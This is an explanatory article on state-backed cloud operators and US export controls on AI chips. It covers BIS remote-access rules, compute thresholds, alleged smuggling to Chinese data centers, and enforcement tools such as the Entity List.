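# State-owned and national-champion cloud operators that break AI compute rules

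## What a state-backed cloud operator is and why ordinary enforcement fails against it

A state-backed cloud operator is a company that runs data centers or sells computing power ("compute") with a government's ownership, control or deliberate favor. These companies matter to AI policy because advanced AI models need thousands of specialized chips, which many developers rent from data center owners. Governments that want to influence who builds powerful AI have therefore written rules about chips and compute. The most important are US export controls, which the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies to chips and servers worldwide.

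BIS has no police powers abroad, so it relies on the host state for much of the work of catching and stopping violations. The host state is the country where the operator works or whose jurisdiction it is under. This arrangement works poorly when the host state also owns or backs the operator. Analysts disagree about whether an outside government should then punish the company, build limits into the chips, admit the company on conditions, or stop trying to enforce the rules.

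### Kinds of operator

A state-owned operator is one in which the government holds the controlling stake, and China Telecom is the clearest example. The central government owns all of the parent group, which controls the listed company. The listed company runs a large public cloud, with its own AI chips, alongside its phone network.

Operators in the Gulf get their capital and political protection from a ruling family or a sovereign wealth fund. G42, an AI and cloud group in Abu Dhabi, has accepted American conditions to get American chips. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and a brother of its president. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund launched Humain in 2025 and controls it, so Humain is strictly speaking state-owned too. But it has more in common with G42 than with China Telecom, because both Gulf companies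 want to buy US chips openly and sell compute to foreigners.

Alibaba has private founders and trades in New York and Hong Kong, but the Chinese state favors it. In 2017 China's science ministry put Alibaba's cloud business on its "national team" for AI and assigned it smart-city systems. Alibaba and G42 are both national champions, meaning companies that a government promotes as the country's lead firm in a field, whoever owns the shares.

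Beijing can replace the head of China Telecom by administrative decision, but it has to influence Alibaba through regulation, contracts and pressure. This difference matters to whether a government could stop its own operator. It matters much less to whether an American inspector can get access, because each of these companies is backed by a government with some reason to refuse.

### The rules such an operator can break

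The basic US rule requires a license from BIS to export an advanced AI chip to certain countries, send it on from one foreign country to another, or transfer it within one. BIS sorts chips by total processing performance (TPP), roughly the chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers it works on. Controls on data-center chips start at a TPP of 4,800, and lower for some very dense chips. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, has a TPP of about 15,800.

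The rules are strictest for Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's client alert, counts two dozen, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. For years BIS presumed it would refuse licenses for China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed this in January 2026 for chips with a TPP under 21,000, such as Nvidia's H200. BIS now reviews license applications for these chips case by case if the exporter meets certain conditions, including that the Chinese recipient screens its own remote customers.

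The headquarters test is meant to stop a Chinese company from escaping destination-based rules by building its data center in Singapore. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send the chips anywhere if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. Exporters became unsure of this after May 2025, when BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. BIS had moved part of the test into that rule. A year later, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the test had applied all along. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) told the law firm's clients that an exporter cannot rely on an address in Singapore, the UAE or Malaysia. The BIS guidance also let bona fide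 data centers keep using chips they already had "until further notice."

Neither rule covered renting computing capacity. BIS held in advisory opinions in 2009 and 2014 that selling this capacity over a network is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer that could not buy an H100 could therefore rent one in Malaysia, a practice known as remote access.

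BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in force since November 19, 2026, closed much of that gap. Under its new section 744.24, a supplier needs a license to send advanced chips or servers to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data center provides, or will provide, a significant volume of compute to or for companies based in a D:5 country or Macau. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at more than 12 million aggregate TPP, summed over all the chips involved. Sites that pool their workloads over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a cluster between them. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), compute provided "for" a Chinese company includes compute that a non-Chinese customer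 uses to train models on that company's behalf.

If a data center that bought its chips lawfully later starts renting more than the limit to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, and the operator needs a license even if it had no part in the import. Suppliers must be able to show what customer checks the data center performs. If the data center cannot or will not tell them, the law presumes that they know of a forbidden use. An exception covers compute that serves only commercial recommender systems, which rank products or videos for a user, though Katten points out that the preamble seems to give those services only 90 days before they need a license.

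All other operators also have ninety days. One that was already providing compute above the limit when BIS published the rule must get a license by about February 17, 2027 or "face future export restrictions." This is an unusual penalty, and its legal basis looks weak. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition these licenses would lift. It also notes that BIS had urged Congress to pass a Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it lacked the power, and that Congress has not done so. With its government's lawyers, a state-backed operator could use these points to challenge the rule.

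### What 12 million TPP amounts to

The limit of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s at 15,800 TPP each, close to the 750 that TechCrunch calculated, as relayed in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). AI servers usually hold eight chips, so an operator could rent out 94 servers and stay under the limit. With chips at the 21,000 TPP line in the January rule, the limit is about 570 chips. Nvidia's later B200 performs 4.5 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, or 36,000 TPP, so 333 of them reach the limit. The limit allows fewer chips with every generation, and it was low to begin with. WilmerHale notes that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a license as a low-volume order.

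This example places a cluster of 512 H100s, or 8.1 million TPP, in different locations. Japan is the foreign location because shipments there need no license based on destination alone, whereas the November rule added that requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

| Where the 512 chips go | License? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A data center in China | Yes | The destination, from the first chip |
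| A data center in Tokyo that a Chinese operator owns | Yes | Headquarters test, from the first chip |
| A Japanese company's hall of 2,000 H100s, which rents 512 to a Chinese company | Probably not | Under 12 million TPP, and a quarter of the hall |
| A Japanese company's hall of 900 H100s, which rents 512 to a Chinese company | Yes, on BIS's reading | The Chinese company uses 57% of the hall |
| The hall of 2,000 again, but with B200s throughout | Yes | 512 B200s come to 18.4 million TPP |

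The fourth row depends on BIS's claim, in the preamble to the November rule, that the older headquarters control already applied wherever a Chinese company was the direct or indirect buyer or remotely used more than half of a data center's compute. BIS adds that companies in breach should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments contestable. Oddly, under the first two rows, a Chinese operator asking for H200-class chips has since January received a case-by-case review if the data center is in China but a presumption of refusal if it is in Tokyo.

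It is also unclear which customers' usage should be added together. WilmerHale describes counting everything that all the restricted companies receive at a site, while Katten advises operators to track each customer group against the limit. A Japanese operator with two unrelated Chinese customers using 500 H100s each would need a license under the first reading but not the second.

### Four steps, and who has to cooperate

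In a typical export-control case, somebody detects a violation, investigators inspect the site, an authority orders the company to stop, and a court or agency penalizes it.

Detection is the part of enforcement that depends least on the host state. *China acquired recently banned Nvidia chips in Super Micro, Dell servers* (Baptista, Potkin and Cherney, Reuters, April 2024) drew on hundreds of Chinese tender documents in public databases. It reported that ten Chinese entities had obtained servers with banned Nvidia chips in the three months or so after the controls widened in November 2023. The reporters could not establish whether the sellers had drawn on older stock, and Nvidia said the tenders specified products that were widely available before the restrictions, so the documents prove that the entities obtained the chips but not that anyone broke the rules. Rentals are harder to detect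 from outside, since no server changes hands and the evidence is in the operator's customer records. A willing host state can help a good deal with these. Malaysia's trade minister, according to The Vanguard USA, said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

BIS carries out end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that goods are at the location declared in the paperwork, but its officers can enter buildings in a foreign country only with that country's consent. In China, the commerce ministry must agree to each visit. China's Data Security Law also forbids companies to give data stored in the country to foreign law enforcement without official approval. If the suspect is a private smuggler, a friendly government could remove these obstacles, but if the government owns the data center, BIS needs consent from the party it suspects.

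BIS can make Nvidia, a server maker or any foreign company that needs American technology obey an order to stop. Only the Chinese authorities can shut down a data center in Guangzhou, and they could do so only if someone had broken a Chinese law. Baptista and colleagues reported that buying and selling the banned chips is legal in China. The US license requirement makes the export an offense under American law but does not affect whether the purchase is legal under Chinese law, so even a Chinese regulator who wanted to help BIS would have no statute to enforce.

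It is also doubtful that the Chinese government sincerely wants to stop the trade, since parts of the state were among the buyers in those tenders, including the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Hubei Earthquake Administration, a state-run aviation research center and an investment company belonging to the Heilongjiang provincial government. Chinese procurement rules require state buyers to check that a supplier can deliver before they sign, so officials had confirmed, as part of their ordinary duties, that the chips were available. The purchases were small, with several dozen chips at most in each. But an official asked to stop the trade would be shutting down a supplier to his colleagues, and if that supplier were a state-owned cloud, he might also cut off his own ministry's computers. By contrast, when the same tenders named a Taiwanese server maker, Gigabyte, Taiwan's economy ministry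 said that it expected Taiwanese companies to respect US export controls.

Baptista and colleagues note that violations can bring six-figure dollar fines and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. To enforce these penalties, the United States needs assets or a defendant within reach, or a host country willing to extradite. On its own, it can refuse future shipments or put the company on the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign parties that may receive US-controlled goods only with a license, which BIS usually refuses. The November rule adds a threat of trade measures against countries that tolerate evasion. How much any of this hurts depends on what the operator still expects to receive. G42 and Humain have built their plans on licensed American chips. China Telecom had little to lose while BIS presumed refusal for everything, though the January opening for H200-class chips gives Chinese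 operators a little more to lose.

### Cloud providers as the first check

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies renting out compute should act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers, as banks do against money laundering and airlines do in aviation security. At first glance, this would ease the burden on inspectors. A provider would secure the models it hosts, record who used how much compute, verify what customers say about themselves and their work, and cut off those who break the rules. It already has much of the information it needs. From billing data and basic technical data on hardware use, a provider can probably tell whether a job is training a large model or only running one, and how much compute it has used. It cannot see finer details, such as the training data, without access to the customer's code and data.

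The November rule already makes the data center's customer checks the main evidence of whether a shipment is lawful. The supplier collects this evidence, and BIS can punish the supplier, so the checks have some force over an operator that buys through official channels and wants to keep doing so. No supplier asks for this evidence when an operator gets its servers from an unknown reseller.

Banks file reports on their customers because an independent supervisor can fine them or take away their license. Without such a supervisor, a cloud operator can still carry out the intermediary's four tasks, but nobody outside can rely on the results. The company under suspicion keeps the records and decides whether to cut off customers, and its largest customer may be its owner. Heim and colleagues say that their scheme depends on adoption by many countries, because AI work would otherwise move to places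 with weaker oversight. With a state-backed operator, the work doesn't have to move, because the data center is already under a government that may have wanted the work done there.

They also insist that an AI company with its own data centers should not escape the checks by calling its usage internal. Alibaba both trains its Qwen models and runs the cloud, so someone above both businesses would have to apply that principle to it. In China, that means the government, which put Alibaba's cloud on the national team.

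## What state-backed operators are known or alleged to have done

Outsiders cannot see these operators' purchase and customer records, so researchers and reporters have worked from internet scans, planning papers, loan filings and public tenders. Most of the detailed allegations concern China. In those cases it is usually fairly clear that somebody there had, or wanted, a chip that needed a US license, but it is much harder to establish whether a state-backed operator broke a rule.

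US export regulations forbid anyone to buy, store, use or finance a controlled item that they know was exported illegally. A company that only houses a smuggled server, or lends money against it, can break US law without importing anything, but an investigator would have to show that the company knew about the illegal export.

### Chips on China Telecom's network

In October 2026 Lava, an Israeli security firm, said it had found 32 Nvidia B300 chips at internet addresses that appeared to be in China. The B300 is more powerful than the B200, so it is well above the 21,000 TPP line in the January rule.

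Lava found the chips through DCGM Exporter, an Nvidia program that tracks temperature, workload and faults in a server's chips. The program publishes its readings on a web page, along with each chip's exact model and unique ID. Anyone who finds the page's address can read it unless a firewall or password protects it. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) describes four scans between March and May 2026, in which Lava found more than 12,000 chips on some 2,000 exposed servers worldwide, including 1,967 chips in China. Lava's October post gave a figure of 4,724 for China, presumably from later or wider scans.

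According to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*, the name China Telecom came from a report in The Information, not from Lava. Lava warned that a proxy or tunnel could route traffic through China for a machine that is somewhere else, and said its finding "does not establish that any export-control violation occurred." Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* was less careful and said the chips were in China Telecom's "server racks," though it acknowledged that Lava could not locate them. The article has no reply from China Telecom. Nvidia did not dispute the finding, but called smuggling "a nonfactor" and "a drop in the bucket" next to the computing power China already has.

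An internet address shows which network carries a machine's traffic. China Telecom is one of China's main internet providers, so it assigns addresses to many machines it doesn't own. The 32 chips, probably in four servers of eight, could be part of its own cloud. They could also belong to a customer who rents floor space and power in a China Telecom data center, or to a company that keeps them in its own building and gets only its internet connection from China Telecom.

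Lava's results elsewhere don't settle this. Its largest group of exposed machines was on the network of Voltage Park, an American cloud provider, which confirmed that customers had set up all 71 of the exposed DCGM monitors. This shows who ran the monitors but not who owned the chips, because people who rent AI servers usually install their own software on machines that the provider bought. The unique IDs might identify the owner if Nvidia or the server maker can match them to a sale, though Nvidia's reply did not mention any attempt to do so.

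China Telecom has places to put such servers. In May 2026 C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, reported that the company's Xinjiang subsidiary runs at least four data centers. But the company had little obvious need for 32 B300s. Williams, in *One of the world's largest mobile networks will train its trillion-parameter strong*, relayed the company's 2024 claim that it had trained two large language models on tens of thousands of Chinese-made chips. Four servers look more like a test purchase or a customer's equipment than part of a plan to train models on American hardware.

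### Plans for 115,000 chips in Xinjiang and Qinghai

In July 2025, Bloomberg reported plans involving far more chips. Its reporters read investment approvals, tenders and company filings for 39 data centers, mostly in the western regions of Xinjiang and Qinghai, and found that the builders intended to install more than 115,000 Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. The documents contain no explanation of where the chips would come from. According to RCR Wireless, local governments approved the projects in the last quarter of 2024, and by June 2025 at least seven were under construction or had won tenders to supply AI computing.

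About 70% of the computing power, or roughly 80,500 chips, was to go into a single compound in Yiwu County, Xinjiang. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* calls the compound state-owned, while RCR Wireless writes that the regional government backs it. State ownership would mean that a state-owned operator was planning to buy banned chips, whereas a government that only backed the site may have done no more than offer land and cheap electricity to private tenants. Local officials were advertising a 20% discount on power. The only company Bloomberg named was Nyocor, a Tianjin energy firm that planned to install 625 servers with about 5,000 H100s, starting with 250 servers.

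These plans call for far more restricted chips than US officials believed were in China. Two senior Biden administration officials estimated that the whole country had around 25,000, less than a third of what the Yiwu compound alone would need. People familiar with US investigations told Bloomberg that they had not heard of the Xinjiang projects and doubted that any black-market network could supply over 100,000 chips. Nvidia replied that asking for restricted chips online is very different from building a working data center, and that it doesn't support or repair such products. The lack of support is a serious obstacle for a cluster of tens of thousands of chips, which usually needs Nvidia's engineers to run well, but less of one for a few hundred servers. The Xinjiang government and the industry ministry did not respond.

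The Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* reports that Bloomberg confirmed the companies' construction site outside Yiwu. Tom's Hardware reported that work was continuing but found no direct proof that the chips had arrived or would arrive. Chinese officials said that Xinjiang already had a data center with 24,000 petaflops of computing power, which press reports equated with 12,000 H100s. That figure is a conversion from computing speed, based on about two petaflops per H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, so Chinese chips could produce the same total.

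In Qinghai, the best evidence of what an operator installed points to Chinese chips. TelecomTV's *As China sidelines Nvidia, Huawei and Alibaba step up* reported in September 2025 that China Unicom, another state-owned carrier, had put thousands of processors from Alibaba's chip arm, T-Head, into its data center in Xining, the provincial capital. It is unclear whether this center was among the 39. In Xinjiang, C4ADS found references to American and Taiwanese technology in government documents on data center projects from 2024 and 2025. C4ADS counted products below the export-control thresholds as well as above them, so this does not show that H100s arrived either. Beijing has since barred foreign chips from state-funded data centers, which makes it less likely that anyone finished the Yiwu compound as planned.

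The planning papers are weak evidence of purchases. Applicants who want land and cheap power have an incentive to list the best chip on the market, even if they have no supplier. The papers are better evidence about local officials, who approved projects that openly specified hardware under a US ban.

### Loans against Nvidia servers in Shanghai

In November 2026 Bloomberg reported on loan filings from a Shanghai site called the Yangtze River Delta Project, in an account carried by The Straits Times as *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. According to the filings, a company called Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged a GB300 NVL72 as security for a 96 million yuan loan from Shanghai Innovation Bank. A GB300 NVL72 is a cabinet the size of a very large fridge, with 72 chips of the same Blackwell Ultra generation as the B300. A lender has more reason than a planning office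 to check that the hardware exists. Bloomberg entered the serial number from the filing into a public warranty database, which listed Gigabyte of Taiwan as the maker and gave a matching model name. Gigabyte declined to say whom it had sold the rack to.

Shanghai Kezhan, another company at the site, described a server with Blackwell chips when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025 from a finance-leasing firm that a local Shanghai government agency wholly owns. Kezhan also disclosed 32 servers with H200s at the site, or about 256 chips if each server held the usual eight, but gave no serial numbers for them. This lender has the clearest state ownership, but the machine that Bloomberg could identify most firmly belongs to a different loan.

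Neither borrower looks like a state-backed operator, and the state's known role in the project is limited to financing. A company in Tokyo ultimately owns 83% of Kezhan. Shuoyao says it is a service provider to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that the United States blacklisted in November 2026 and that denies wrongdoing.

How much the leasing firm understood is uncertain. Bloomberg concluded that some Chinese financial institutions, including ones with government ties, knew that restricted hardware was entering the country and were willing to lend against it. This seems right, since a lender that takes a server as security needs to know what it is worth. But a leasing firm could approve such a loan without anyone senior in government hearing of it, and Bloomberg reported no instruction from senior officials. Its reporters could not reach either lender, and Nvidia did not respond to their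 questions.

Some of the hardware may also be legal. A third borrower, Shanghai Longjie, borrowed 200 million yuan from Shanghai Innovation Bank against servers with Nvidia's older Hopper-generation chips, which include the H100 and H200. Bloomberg could not establish whether the shipments had US approval. *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department has approved some sales of Nvidia and AMD chips, and that Congress released information on the approvals in November 2026. The Blackwell machines are much less likely to have been licensed, because President Trump has said that he does not want those chips going to China for now.

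### Purchases by public bodies and the military

The clearest records of purchases come from public bodies that are not cloud operators. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, published in July 2026, covers contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and finds that universities and research institutes procured at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million. The most relevant buyer is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-owned institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It awarded a contract for four Nvidia A100s, a model that has needed a license for China since October 2022. The ministry regulates China Telecom and the rest of the industry, so the operators' own regulator is linked to restricted-chip purchases, as are the state buyers in the 2024 tenders.

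Four chips of a model from 2020 prove little about smuggling. The supplier could have imported them before the ban, and C4ADS's only evidence on this point is that the supplier was not an authorized Nvidia distributor. The total of 56 may also be slightly too high, because C4ADS does not make clear whether it includes twelve chips, ten of them gaming cards, from a tender that Shanghai Maritime University had not yet awarded.

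The true number may be much higher, though. In a September follow-up, C4ADS (2026) argued that its figures almost certainly understate the trade because it searched only about six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents named. Buyers often include the chips in large orders for many products. The study also identified 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that reached Hong Kong and mainland China through third countries between 2023 and 2025.

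Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, analyzed more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 through 2025 for WireScreen, a corporate intelligence company. The PLA is the People's Liberation Army, China's military. According to WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), more than 540 of these records specify an AI chip by model. The A100 appears in 177 of them, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. Nvidia made the A800 and H800 to comply with the first US controls.

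These are counts of records, and one record can cover a single chip or hundreds. Some of the purchases may have been legal, since the records start three years before the chip controls and Nvidia could sell the A800 to most Chinese buyers for about a year. Some tenders failed, which Costello takes as a sign that the controls raised costs without cutting off supply. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls* describes the military in its text as "seeking ways to acquire" the chips, a weaker claim than its headline. These problems apply less to the largest contract that WireScreen documented, in which the National University of Defense Technology paid, or agreed to pay, about $55 million for a cluster of 474 servers. The university has been on the Entity List since 2015, so the age and model of the chips matter much less to whether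 the purchase was legal.

The Chinese military's Joint Logistics Support Force agreed to buy $2.8 million of computing time from Paratera, a company that sells access to other people's servers. This contract resembles the problem of state-backed clouds more closely than the others because the access is remote and within China, so there is no shipment for customs to stop. WireScreen does not describe Paratera as state-owned, but state-owned clouds can offer the same service. C4ADS reports that China Telecom's Xinjiang subsidiary already serves bodies designated as military or intelligence agencies.

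WireScreen does not allege that Nvidia knew of the purchases. The Wire China listed Nvidia partners that had won bids to supply blacklisted and military-linked buyers, and only two of them replied to the publication. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington accused the United States of using national security as a pretext to blacklist Chinese companies, but did not address the chips in the remarks The Wire China quoted.

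### How many restricted chips China has

The estimate of 25,000 chips is the only total that US officials have given in these cases. It dates from 2025 or earlier and is probably too low by now. Tom's Hardware has since cited a report that Chinese buyers smuggled in $1 billion of Nvidia chips during three months of 2025. At roughly $500,000 for an eight-chip server, that would be 16,000 chips. The Vanguard USA mentions a New York case over the diversion of $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers, in which a broker has pleaded guilty. If all of those servers reached China, they would hold 40,000 chips at the same price, more than the officials' estimate for the whole country.

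Nvidia's position has shifted too. The Decoder reported that in 2025 its chief executive denied there was any evidence of diversion, while Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, treated smuggling as an established fact. In October 2026 the company said that diversion came to less than half of one percent in recent court cases, but did not specify what this was a percentage of. Nvidia also said approved countries have "tens of millions" of its chips in service, and half of one percent of ten million would be 50,000 chips.

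Prices suggest that chips are still scarce in China. Industry sources told Reuters that a B300 server sold there for about 7 million yuan ($1 million) after a crackdown on smuggling, nearly double the earlier price, according to OODA Loop's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at $1 million in China*. At that price, the four servers on China Telecom's network would have cost about $4 million. It is hard to see how anyone could have bought the Yiwu compound's roughly 10,000 servers in such a tight market.

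### Who bought, who hosted and who paid

Sorting the cases by what the state-backed party did shows how uneven the evidence is.

| What happened | Main case | Evidence that it happened | Evidence that it broke US rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state-backed operator bought chips | The Yiwu compound | Weak: plans, with no confirmed delivery | None unless chips arrived |
| A state-backed operator hosted chips | China Telecom's 32 B300s | Moderate: live readings, but uncertain location and ownership | Weak for China Telecom itself |
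| The state financed chips | The Shanghai leasing firm's loan | Strong for the loan, fairly strong for the server | Moderate: depends on what the firm knew |
| A public body or military unit bought chips | The A100s and the defense university's cluster | Strong for the contracts | Moderate: old stock explains some |

The most serious accusation, that a state-owned cloud bought thousands of banned chips, has the weakest evidence. This may be because it hasn't happened. It may also be because a large operator can buy privately, while a university or an army unit must usually publish a tender and a small borrower must describe its collateral, so outside researchers would find the small buyers first whatever the large ones were doing.

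China Telecom could quickly identify the customer behind each address, which would improve the hosting evidence more than anything else. US investigators cannot make it do so, and it has little reason to volunteer an answer that would either incriminate it or expose a paying customer.

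## The case for punishing the operator and cutting off its suppliers

People who favor punishment want violations to lead to penalties for China Telecom and for everyone who sells to it, repairs its machines or lends it money. They want this even though they don't expect the company to open its customer records, or Beijing to force it to.

The bipartisan US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party made this argument at length in April 2026. It quoted a complaint by House members that inspections of exported equipment in China can take months to arrange and that Chinese security personnel escort the inspectors. The complaint was about chipmaking machines, but inspectors would have the same trouble at a state-owned data center. The Committee also considers existing penalties too weak. Smugglers know that prosecutors find export cases hard to prove, and exporters know that the law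 caps civil fines, so many treat the likely penalty as "a tolerable cost of doing business."

Punishment can work only if the operator needs something the United States and its allies control. The Committee believes China "could not field a competitive AI industry" without foreign chipmaking machines and memory, American chips rented abroad, and capabilities stolen from American models. That claim is probably too strong, since China Telecom says it has trained large models on Chinese chips. But buyers who pay $1 million for a smuggled B300 server evidently don't think Chinese chips are good enough.

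Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also threatened financial sanctions. "We have the ability to sanction them," he said in July 2026 of foreign developers that steal from American companies to build their models, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). The next day he wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table," as Güldoğan (2026) reported in *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft*. Both remarks concerned distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model, rather than smuggled chips. But Treasury has since become directly involved in chip policy. BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the November rule to Treasury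 and the National Security Council.

BIS's May 2026 guidance let data centers keep using chips they already had, including chips that Chinese companies had bought without the required license. In *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), Jack Burnham, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, urged the Commerce Department to start revoking that access.

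### Refusals by the supplier

A supplier can stop selling without a government order. US investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia put the company on an internal "no-sell" list the next month, according to The Free Press Journal. BIS did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until November 2026. Nvidia can act this quickly because it doesn't have to meet a legal test or publish its reasons. But it can reverse its decision at any time, and other sellers can ignore it.

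The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that, under the November rule, BIS may inform a company by letter that particular goods present an unacceptable risk of ending up in a restricted data center. A supplier that could otherwise choose whether to sell the goods then needs a license to send them. The letter binds only the company that receives it, so the operator can still try another seller.

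An operator that loses its supplier also loses spare parts, updates and repairs. How much this hurts is uncertain. The Committee stresses that chipmaking machines need constant upkeep, but it also cites a report that Chinese factories had used second-hand parts and outside engineers to upgrade older machines from ASML, the Dutch manufacturer, well enough to keep producing advanced phone and AI chips. AI servers are probably easier to maintain than ASML's machines, because a technician can replace a failed card with one from another server. The operator would need Nvidia's engineers most when running thousands of chips on a single training job.

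Suppliers have more control over software. BIS confirmed in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) that it controls a software key much as it controls the product the key unlocks, even if the key only renews an existing license. If the software that manages a cluster needs a new key every year, BIS can block the renewal without touching the hardware. Blocking renewals has no effect on programs that never check for a key, and an operator can replace some of the others with open-source software.

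### The Entity List

A committee of officials, mainly from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, decides who goes on the Entity List. It can add a foreign company without a conviction if specific facts give it reasonable cause to believe that the company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. This low standard of proof suits cases like China Telecom's, in which outsiders can see suspicious chips but can't show who bought them. BIS listed Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing, because it saw a significant risk of diversion, while the Commerce and Justice departments were still investigating whether the company had committed a crime.

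A listing binds anyone, anywhere, who supplies the listed company with goods covered by US export rules, including a reseller in Dubai who lawfully bought a server and wants to sell it on. The seller needs a license, which BIS normally presumes it will deny unless the seller persuades it otherwise. Most listings cover everything subject to the regulations, even ordinary routers and office software. Megaspeed's listing took effect immediately, with 30 days' grace for shipments already on the way.

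A listed operator can keep using the chips it has, and its customers can keep renting from it. Advanced chips for China need a license with or without a listing, so a Chinese operator mainly loses the more lenient review that BIS introduced in January for H200-class chips. That loss could still be large. According to the Committee, Beijing approved H200 purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and press reports suggested that more than 400,000 chips could reach China's leading AI companies. If BIS listed Alibaba, it would go back to refusing licenses for Alibaba's share.

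The Committee wants Congress to restrict those sales in any case. It supports the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would require licenses for advanced AI chips going to countries of concern, and the SCALE Act, which would tie export limits to what China can produce itself. These restrictions would weaken the Entity List as a punishment, because an operator with no purchases to lose has little to fear from a listing. Supporters could consistently reply that they want to keep chips from China whatever its companies do, but that policy gives an operator no reason to start obeying the rules.

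BIS has also listed AI developers, including the language model maker Zhipu AI in January 2025, and the Committee wants it to consider listing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Alibaba develops models and runs a cloud, so BIS could list it for either business, and a dispute about its models would also affect its cloud customers.

### Goods made abroad

Nvidia has most of its AI chips made in Taiwan, so export rules that applied only to shipments from the United States would not cover them. Under its foreign direct product rules, BIS claims authority over certain foreign-made goods if their makers used American technology, software or tools. Each rule covers a particular combination of goods, destinations, buyers and uses. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule for advanced AI chips now applies to shipments to any country.

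Suppose a Taiwanese factory makes an H100, another Taiwanese company builds it into a server, and a Chinese state cloud buys the server from a distributor in Singapore. Every company that sells or ships the chip has to follow the US rules, even though it never enters the United States. Foreign manufacturers can often avoid those rules by arguing that the chip is only a small part of their product, but the server maker can't, because the November rule excludes that argument for chips going to restricted data centers, as Morrison Foerster explains.

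For less advanced goods, BIS can extend its authority one company at a time by adding a footnote to a company's Entity List entry. Specified foreign-made goods then need a license when that company is involved in the deal. BIS did this in December 2024 for a group of companies connected with advanced chip production. It could write a similar footnote for a cloud operator, covering the memory or network equipment it buys from Korea or Taiwan.

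The same rules can also weaken the operator's Chinese suppliers, which still use foreign factories. In October 2024 researchers found a part made by TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, inside Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI chip that competes with Nvidia's. According to the Committee, TSMC had made nearly three million of these parts for Sophgo, a Chinese design company that presented them as its own and passed them to Huawei. TSMC then faced a potential penalty of $1 billion. The case supports the Committee's claim that Chinese chips depend on foreign factories, but it also shows that a customer could deceive a manufacturer with strong reasons to be careful.

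### Subsidiaries

Until September 2025, the Entity List applied only to the companies named on it (Swanson 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). A listed company could therefore buy through an unlisted subsidiary, unless someone showed that the goods were really for the parent. The Affiliates Rule closed this gap by extending a listing to any foreign company in which listed parties together own at least 50%, directly or indirectly (Dechert 2026, *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal*). If one listed phone company owned 30% of a data center and another owned 25%, the rule would cover the data center because their combined stake is 55%.

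BIS suspended the rule in November 2025 for a year, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension through January 10, 2027. The rule returns after that date unless BIS acts again. Until then, BIS has to name each subsidiary it wants to cover, as it did when it listed six other companies along with Megaspeed.

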